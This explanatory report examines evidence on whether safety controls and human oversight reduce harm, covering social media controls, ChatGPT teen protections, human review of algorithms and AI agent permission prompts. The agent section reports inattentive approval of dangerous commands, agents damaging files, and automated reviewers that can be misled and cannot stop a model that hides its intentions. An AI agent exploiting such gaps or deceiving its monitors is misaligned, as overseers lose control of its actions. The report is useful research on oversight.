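Few people switch on optional safety controls, and researchers have rarely measured whether those who do are harmed less. The best figures on use come from American lawsuits that accuse social media companies of designing their apps to keep children hooked. The companies had to hand over internal documents. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a paper for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compares those documents with what TikTok and Meta tell European regulators.

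| Control | Share using it | How it starts |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily limit reminder | 77% to 91% of users | On by default |
| TikTok screen-time breaks | About 1.5% of users | User switches it on |
| TikTok sleep reminders | 0.7% to 1.8% of users | User switches it on |
| Instagram "Take a Break" | 0.4% of teenagers | User switches it on |
| Instagram parental supervision | 0.38% of young US users | Parent and teenager opt in |
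| Facebook parental supervision | 0.15% of minors | Parent and teenager opt in |
| Instagram "Not Interested" | 0.029% of users | User presses it on a post |

The TikTok figures cover January 2024 to January 2025. More than 40 times as many people had the daily limit reminder on as had either of the other two tools on, and TikTok had made the reminder a default in 2023. The tools differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the default, but daily limit reminders are unlikely to be 40 times as popular as sleep reminders. The daily limit figure is also a poor measure of demand because it counts everyone who left the reminder on, including people who dismiss it every day.

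Before it launched "Take a Break", Meta forecast that 99% of teenagers would not use the feature, and it expected no noticeable effect on time spent or revenue.

The last row of the table matters for the feed controls in the previous section. In the more favourable audit of YouTube, "Not interested" cut unwanted recommendations by 88%. If Instagram's button worked equally well and its users had average feeds, the reduction across the platform would be about 0.026%:

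0.00029 × 0.88 = 0.00026

### Why people leave controls off

Part of the reason so few people use the breaks is that many don't know about them. TikTok found that 37% of users knew its screen-time tools existed. Even if everyone who used the breaks came from that group, only about 4% of the people who knew about the tools used the breaks (1.5 / 37). Telling everyone about the breaks would therefore raise their use to roughly 4%, if the newly informed behaved like those who already knew.

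Lack of interest doesn't seem to fully explain low use either. Two expert reports give different figures, 20% and 59%, for the share of users who told TikTok they wanted more help managing their time. In a nine-country survey about Instagram, 38% of respondents felt they had spent more time on the app than they would have liked. People often say they want to change a habit and then do nothing, so these answers probably overstate how many would use a better tool.

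The settings also take work to reach. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to adjust TikTok's tools. Parental supervision requires both the parent and the teenager to act, and the teenager may not want to be supervised. Teenagers on Instagram could also avoid the restrictions on one account by opening a second and switching to it.

Time limits also require self-control that their users lack. One TikTok document described minors as having "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively". Another reported that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos that urged them to take a break. A default setting can show these videos to every teenager but can't make them stop using the app.

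### How much a safety tool may cut

TikTok's managers also limited how far the tools could reduce use. According to a message that Kentucky quotes in its lawsuit, the company's head of research and development could accept a 5% drop in time spent among groups such as minors and excessive users. Product teams then had to check new tools against this "guardrail" and against limits on how many users TikTok could lose. An employee warned that one test could reduce advertising revenue.

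Chapman and Steinberg read the 5% as the most a tool could cut users' time on TikTok. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent at least 242 minutes a day on the app, and a 5% cut from 242 minutes would leave about 230, or 3 hours and 50 minutes. TikTok staff had discussed research in which minors who spent over three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health. A tool that passed the test would have left these users well above three hours, though the link in that research may partly reflect unhappy teenagers using social media more.

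The tools' measured effect was also small. In randomised tests, they cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, according to one of the plaintiffs' experts. The average user under 15 spent 104 minutes a day on the app, so for them this would be a cut of 10% to 14%, which is larger than the guardrail seemed to permit. The test may have covered heavier users, or the limit may have changed. The default 60-minute prompt had a much weaker result, according to Kentucky's complaint, with teenagers' average use falling from 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

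Minutes of use are a crude measure, because ten minutes at midnight probably matter more than ten minutes after school. Between midnight and 5 a.m., 19% of TikTok's users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active. According to an Instagram presentation, notifications started a third of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. Some of those teenagers would have opened the app anyway. But silencing notifications at night requires nothing of the teenager, and since 2023 TikTok has withheld push notifications from minors starting at 9 or 10 p.m., depending on their age. The released documents contain no results from TikTok's tests of notification limits.

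The plaintiffs cite a Meta document that let changes to the ranking system worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users overall. The looser limit appears to show that Meta tolerated more danger for teenagers, but it may instead reflect the size of the group, since results for smaller groups are noisier and engineers often set looser thresholds for them.

### What the lawsuits have and haven't settled

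Nearly all of this comes from filings by the plaintiffs, whose experts chose which documents to quote. Many of the documents are undated, most concern American users, and some predate current features such as Instagram's Teen Accounts, which Meta launched in 2024. The companies object that they have not had a full chance to offer other evidence or their own reading of the data. That objection weakens the claims about motive, since a sentence from a manager's message can mislead without its context, more than it weakens the uptake figures, since 0.38% seems low in any context.

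The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people and say they have acted to make the platforms safe (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Meta has appealed, ABC News reported in July (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Shortly before a trial, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama $100 million (Moon, *TikTok will pay Alabama $100 million to settle social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026).

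None of these outcomes establishes whether a particular control works, but a Texas ruling comes closer. In September 2026 a judge decided without a jury that TikTok had intentionally misled the public about its safety standards, as Stan reported in *A Texas judge has found TikTok liable for misleading parents* (2026). Law360's *Texas Judge Finds TikTok Let Minors See Harmful Content* adds that the misleading claims included some about the effectiveness of the app's "restricted mode", which is supposed to filter out content unsuitable for some audiences.

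### What European risk assessments leave out

The EU's Digital Services Act should have led platforms to publish such figures without a lawsuit. It requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose each year, including risks to minors and to people's mental health, and to adopt "effective" measures against them. Chapman and Steinberg found that TikTok's and Meta's assessments described many tools but included hardly any evidence that they worked.

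TikTok reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered keywords or hashtags by March 2025. That total doesn't show what share of users this is, how many were teenagers, or how much filtered material still got through. Meta reported that Facebook had removed 6.8 million pieces of content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders in three months. This figure would rise if moderation improved or if people posted more of the material. Meta's assessments present its parental supervision tools as a protection without mentioning how few families use them.

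The companies clearly could do better, because their own staff track uptake by age group and run randomised tests. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, and it also criticised the company's risk assessment and mitigations.

An outside test suggests that many protections for European children remain easy to avoid. Testers for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations' *Protection of minors on social media platforms* (2026) opened accounts for fictitious 13-year-olds on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube between March and June. No platform checked the stated age. Four of the five set a time limit by default, but some of the reminders were easy to dismiss. Facebook's limit was an hour a day, and its reminder included an option to ignore the limit until the next day.

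TikTok's restricted mode was off by default on the 13-year-old's account, and the app asked for a reason when testers tried to turn it on. Testers could also choose the role of parent for that account in Family Pairing, TikTok's parental control system, but they did not complete the link to a second account, so this may not be a usable loophole. The federation campaigns for stricter rules and believes all five platforms are breaking the law. Its test is good evidence about menus and defaults, which anyone can check, but it did not observe real children, so it can't show how much harm the weaknesses cause them.

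### What happens when nobody can switch it off

Meta's recent settlements make some of these options mandatory. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), Meta agreed in August 2026 to change Facebook and Instagram for American teenagers and to pay up to about $18 billion under a multistate deal and a separate Texas deal combined. Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the multistate deal, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026).

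Ortutay and Grantham-Philips reported in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (2026) that under-18s will get a limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Most of the rules last ten years, and all apply only in the United States. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes muted notifications during school hours and daily limits that teenagers can't turn off.

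This deals with low uptake, but only for teenagers whom Meta identifies as teenagers, so the settlement also calls for stronger age checks and outside audits of those checks. It may not reduce the harm. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, objects that two hours a day of bad recommendations are still bad for a child. Meta points out that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, and it wants TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. Counting only minutes on Instagram would miss this, so an evaluation would need to follow teenagers' total screen time, sleep and mental health, and ideally compare them with those of teenagers in a country without the limits.

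Such limits also restrict what young people can read and say. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports a concern that some of the settlement's concessions would not have survived a constitutional challenge if a law or a court had imposed them.

### Does a different feed change people?

The largest experiments on a control in force concern politics. For three months around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give a random selection of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed in chronological order, while others kept the usual one. They describe the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

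People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

This control therefore looks like a success if the harm is overuse and a failure if it is misinformation. The misinformation result is less certain than it seems, though. Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation in its ordinary feed around the election, so the chronological feed was being compared with a feed that had less misinformation than usual.

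A later experiment on X suggests why switching an algorithm off may change so little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some questions, such as the war in Ukraine, but people who moved the other way did not shift back by a comparable amount. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was switched off. If this explains the result, a control can come too late to undo an algorithm's effects, and experiments that only switch the algorithm off will underestimate those effects.

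Reranking one kind of post may work better than reordering the whole feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect was small but came quickly, and the reranking did not bring in more untrustworthy material, which is a side effect of chronological feeds.

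In all three experiments, researchers assigned people's feeds, so the results don't show what happens when people have to choose one themselves, as Europeans must to get a feed without profiling.

### The tracking prompt

The best evidence that a widely used control reduced a concrete harm comes from phones. In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The request appears on the screen, so users don't have to look for the control, and they can refuse with one tap. Most people refused, according to early estimates.

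Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, examined whether Apple's tracking prompt reduced fraud. They reasoned that less tracking leaves less personal data for companies to lose and criminals to exploit. Because Apple introduced the prompt everywhere at once, they compared American neighbourhoods with more and fewer iPhone users, before and after the change. Where the share of iPhone users was 10% higher, complaints of financial fraud fell by about 3% more.

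iPhone owners tend to be richer than other people, so anything else that changed fraud in richer areas after April 2021 could distort the comparison, though steady differences between neighbourhoods would not. The study also counts complaints, which many victims never make. Even so, it measured something that hurts people, while the other studies of controls in this section mostly measured minutes, posts or opinions.

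### Parental controls in chatbots

Much of this history is repeating with chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025 and added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, in August 2026. Some safeguards apply automatically, but parental controls are separate, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts before they can use the parental controls. The teenager can later disconnect, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

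ChatGPT's parental controls filter sensitive content by default. Quiet Hours, which block access at set times, and Study Mode, which gives hints instead of answers, are off until someone turns them on, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian guide *Батьківський контроль у ChatGPT* (2026). If families treat these two settings as they do TikTok's, most will leave them off.

Evidence on whether people use safety controls is indirect so far, but it isn't promising. *French parents underestimate children's AI use, survey finds* (The News International, 2026) describes a French survey in which 40% of children aged 11 and 12 used general AI tools such as ChatGPT every week, but only 26% of parents realised it. Parents are unlikely to set up controls for tools they don't know their child uses. Many users are also too young for the teenage version. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least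 13, but *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) found that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have tried a chatbot or AI companion.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, also tested whether the protections work for those who do have them. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers posing as teenagers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, using the same prompts before and after the August launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that its answers in a crisis had generally become shorter and better. But after the launch it still failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.

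The alerts to parents performed worst. OpenAI says it notifies a linked parent in certain high-risk situations, but testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. Overall, 450 prompts triggered only two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The alerts came only from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

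OpenAI disputes the method. It told NPR that linking takes several hours to become active and that the testers had not waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than that and still sent no alerts. If he is right, the delay could explain only some of the missing alerts.

A system may also wait for a pattern by design, since parents who get alerts about every gloomy remark or piece of fiction will soon ignore them. But it may then miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time, and a parent who trusts the alerts may assume that nothing is wrong when none arrive. Scripted conversations can't show how often this happens in real families. The institute also gets some of its funding from the AI industry, including makers of products it tests, although it says it keeps full control over its findings.

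Teenagers could get around other protections without much skill. They could leave parent-set Study Hours by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version in many days of testing, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the claim. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from how they use the service, and these estimates may be more accurate for real teenagers, whose habits a tester can't easily imitate. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many teenagers have linked accounts, how many users it reclassifies as minors, and how often a conversation that its reviewers consider dangerous leads to an alert.

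## Does letting a person overrule an AI system prevent harmful decisions?

People who can overrule an AI system sometimes make its decisions less harsh or less unequal, but they also let many of its errors through and add some of their own. The user controls in the last two sections let people change what a system does to them, whereas human review usually gives that power to someone else, such as an official, a recruiter or a judge.

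In theory, a person should have the last word because algorithms, though consistent, can be biased or miss unusual circumstances. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for some form of human oversight. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

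Human review reduces harm only if the reviewer notices that an output is wrong, which often requires information the system lacks, and has the time to examine it and the authority to change it. The reviewer's corrections must also outweigh their mistakes. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right. A reviewer who overturns half of the 100 wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones fixes 50 and spoils 45, which prevents only five errors overall. If the reviewer overturned 6% of the right ones, they would spoil 54, and the review would do more harm than good.

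### Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County

The best-known evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a screening tool scores the risk to children whom someone has reported to the authorities. A worker sees the score and decides whether the county should investigate the family. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that the tool alone would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, while the gap in workers' actual decisions was 9 points. The county then supplied better data, and the team recalculated its results in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities* (2022):

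| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (first analysis) | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 points |
| Workers with the tool (first analysis) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Tool alone (new data) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool (new data) | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool (new data) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

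The workers' figures come from their real decisions. The tool never decided alone, so its figures show what would have happened if it had investigated every child it labelled high risk and no others. Both sets of figures cover only the cases in which workers had a choice. The tool would also have investigated more children overall, but that doesn't explain its larger racial disparity. On the new data, it would have investigated Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times for the workers.

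Workers' discretion clearly kept the tool from widening the gap, but they may not have been spotting unfair scores. The tool labelled a larger share of Black children high risk. If workers had investigated 60% of high-risk children and 30% of the rest, regardless of race, the rates would have been 50.4% and 45.0%, a gap of only 5.4 points. Anyone who follows a score loosely will shrink the gap it would have produced, whether or not they have good reasons for departing from it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), an earlier study of the same tool, found no sign that workers' willingness to follow it depended on the child's race.

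It is also unclear whether the tool or the workers were more accurate. The tool was more accurate in the first analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but less accurate in the second (48.4% against 50.4%), so Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion. They add that the tool's predictions can influence the outcomes used to judge it, and that workers were not trying to predict the same things as the tool.

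The last row of the table shows that the gap was 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool and 7.1 points afterwards. Human review looks very successful compared with letting the tool decide, but families saw almost no change compared with having no tool.

An algorithm's score may sometimes correct a person's judgment. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. The researchers suggest that workers had been relying partly on stereotypes and that a low score gave them a better point of comparison.

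### Recruiters and bankers who knew the AI discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI if they knew it was discriminatory (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

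One group decided without an AI's help. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI. The discriminatory AI also pushed choices towards Germans, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

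Participants chose the applicant the AI had graded higher only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, even when the difference in grades was large. They often overruled the AI, but not selectively enough to remove its bias. The AI's influence was fairly weak, but it still reversed the direction of gender discrimination.

Participants had little financial reason to overrule the AI, since most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever one they had. The discriminatory AI predicted performance with about 92% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair one, although the researchers had no separate data to check these figures. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI. The risk of a discrimination lawsuit could change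 those interests for a real employer.

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Centre's summary of the experiment, recommends that organisations monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and show reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test whether either step works.

### Judges with a risk score

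A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how a risk score affects judges' decisions in court cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first paper on the trial by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes it as the first real-world trial of this kind. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. The score uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these estimates into a recommendation, which the judge saw in a random half of cases.

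Nobody can observe whether a person given cash bail would have offended on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later paper by the trial's researchers, used the random assignment to get around this. Both halves should contain about the same share of people who would offend on a signature bond, so the researchers could work out the difference in errors from what they did observe:

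change in errors = 2 × (change in people who offend on a signature bond) + (change in people given cash bail)

Suppose that, in 1,000 cases without the score, 250 people get cash bail and 150 of the others offend. In 1,000 cases with the score, 260 get cash bail and 145 of the others offend. Ten more people got cash bail, but only five of them would have offended, so the other five got it needlessly. The judge made five fewer errors of one kind and five more of the other, and the total did not change:

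2 × (−5) + 10 = 0

In interim data on 1,891 cases, showing the judge the score did not significantly change the error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. It raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation only from 69.9% to 75.5%.

The score alone would probably have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. The score never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could calculate only a range for its errors. Even the most favourable end of that range implied significantly more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. This excess was particularly large for non-white arrestees.

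Whether the judge or the score is better also depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a missed offender. For violent crime, the judge did better than the score if a needless bail was considered at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed offender. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. The score was not clearly better at any weighting tested.

Judicial discretion therefore seems to have protected people from a harsh score, but giving judges the score brought no clear benefit. The final data could change these findings. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges who feel free to reject bad recommendations will also reject some good ones, which limits how much even a better score could help.

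### Can human review make a bad system acceptable?

Green argues that requiring human review can itself cause harm. Green writes that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies require. But the promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, and for the agency and its supplier to blame a junior employee when something goes wrong.

The first part of the argument now looks too sweeping. In Allegheny and Dane counties, people often departed from the algorithm's recommendation, and their decisions were less unequal or less harsh than the algorithm's would have been. The second part depends on what an agency would do if it could not promise human review. If it would run the algorithm unsupervised, review is a valuable protection. If it would not use the algorithm, the right comparison is with unaided staff, and by that comparison the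 racial gap in Allegheny hardly improved. Green surveyed what policies require, so the survey can't show how often agencies adopt a system because they can promise review.

Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of human review works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. Under this rule, an agency would need a trial like the one in Dane County, or at least a realistic test, to show that its staff would catch errors.

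### When an AI agent asks permission

AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, deleting files or making payments. Many ask the user before taking a risky step, so users sometimes have to review hundreds of actions a day.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people pay attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

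An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 (89.6%). The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so ordinary users may be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less.

Other evidence suggests that inattention is common. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, typically because users had switched off the requests. In 31 of the 105, the request showed a command but not what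 it would do to the files, so even a careful reader could have missed the danger.

People seem to pay more attention when they can understand what they are approving. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

In a simulation for people without a software background, participants blocked more AI overreach when they decided on each action individually than when they set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The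 share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for participants who decided on every action individually.

Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the rules decided little in advance. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Individual approval also did at least as well as automated review in Yan's study, unlike in Anthropic's test. Yan's sessions were short and more than a third of the actions were overreach, which probably kept people alert. Dangerous requests are much rarer in ordinary use.

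### What designers have changed

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved most approvals from the user to an automated reviewer. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI introduced a similar option in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that frequent approval requests had led users to remove restrictions altogether, write overly broad rules or approve commands they didn't understand.

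Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This difference favours automated review, but users chose which method to use, and the two groups may have given their agents different tasks. A model, rather than a person, also graded the harm.

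OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its automated reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer is not designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems even when they use automated review.

Designers can also improve the approval requests that remain. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone, and letting users say whether they object to one action or to the whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only show that the user is tired.

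A user who spots a mistake also needs to be able to stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found five in which users could not easily intervene until the agent had finished.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a test of whether human approval works in a particular organisation. Testers would occasionally send reviewers a plausible but wrong proposal, block it before it could take effect, and record whether anyone noticed. They would also track how long reviewers took and how often they rejected or edited proposals. A welfare office could test its reviewers similarly, using invented cases.

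## Do fairness corrections hold up when a system is put to use?

Fairness corrections try to remove a system's bias rather than rely on human reviewers to catch its mistakes. A correction can close a gap between groups in test data and then fail when the system starts to judge new people. Amsterdam corrected a welfare model that had wrongly flagged too many migrants, but in live use the model wrongly flagged too many Dutch citizens instead. Meta's correction for housing ads has kept meeting the targets the company agreed with the US government, but it has disadvantaged advertisers and the people who might have seen the ads.

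### Where unfairness enters

A model that learns from past decisions can learn the prejudices behind them. If welfare officials treated the same paperwork error more harshly when an immigrant made it, their records will link immigrants with wrongdoing. Deleting nationality from the data may not help, because other details, such as postcode, can stand in for it.

Developers can also introduce unfairness through the outcome they choose to predict. A hospital that wants to know who is ill may instead predict whose treatment will be expensive, because costs are easier to measure. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this label bias and advises developers to ask whether the outcome they predict is a good enough substitute for the one they care about.

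Missing data is a third source. The same checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and accidental injuries helped predict strokes. Neither has much to do with strokes, but both identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor. Welfare records have a similar gap. An office usually learns of a serious error in an application only if it investigates, so it knows little about the people it never suspected.

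Engineers can correct a model at three points. Before training, they can change the data, for instance by collecting more cases or making some count more than others. During training, they can penalise unequal treatment, so that the software looks for the model with the lowest total of

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ sets how much accuracy the developers will give up for a smaller gap. After training, they can leave the scores alone and change the decision threshold, perhaps investigating people in one group who score above 0.56 and people in another who score above 0.62. A threshold is the easiest of the three to adjust later. But the office then has to know each applicant's group and openly treat people differently because of it, which discrimination law may forbid.

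### How reweighting works

Amsterdam changed the data, using a technique called reweighting. Suppose a city has 1,000 past cases. Group A has 400, of which officials flagged 200, and group B has 600, of which they flagged 150. The rates are 50% and 25%, and a model trained on these cases will tend to reproduce the difference. To prevent this, engineers give each case a weight:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

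Each case's weight is the share of cases that would fall into its category if flagging had nothing to do with group, divided by the actual share. Group A makes up 40% of the cases, and officials flagged 35% of all cases, so flagged members of A should make up 14% of the total (0.40 × 0.35). They actually make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.7 (0.14 ÷ 0.20).

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
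|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 200 | 0.7 | 140 |
| Group A, not flagged | 200 | 1.3 | 260 |
| Group B, flagged | 150 | 1.4 | 210 |
| Group B, not flagged | 450 | 0.87 | 390 |

The flagging rate is now 35% in both groups (140 of 400 and 210 of 600). Nobody has altered a record, and the finished model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input.

Reweighting is based on the assumption that officials should have flagged both groups equally often. If members of group A did make more errors, perhaps because the form was not in their language, reweighting trains the model to overlook some of them. It also equalises flag rates only in the old data, so engineers have to check separately whether the model's mistakes on new applicants fall equally on both groups.

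### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. That year, the Dutch public learned that a national algorithm had helped create risk profiles in a child care benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city was determined to do better and consulted academics, the consulting firm Deloitte, its own data protection officer and a council of welfare recipients.

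Smart Check was meant to replace a caseworker's first review of each welfare application and select those that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

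For Smart Check, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed to show how each input affects the score. It had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and it sent anyone who scored above 0.56 for investigation. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. Smart Check was still biased, although the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) describes the use of such sensitive information as a common cause of bias in models.

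The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' investigation *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways. It is based on the model's code and on totals supplied by the city. "Blameless" here means the application did not merit investigation.

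| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged (statistical parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model appeared biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures. On the false discovery rate, it appeared biased against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When groups differ in how often their applications merit investigation, developers generally can't equalise all of these measures at once, so they have to choose among them.

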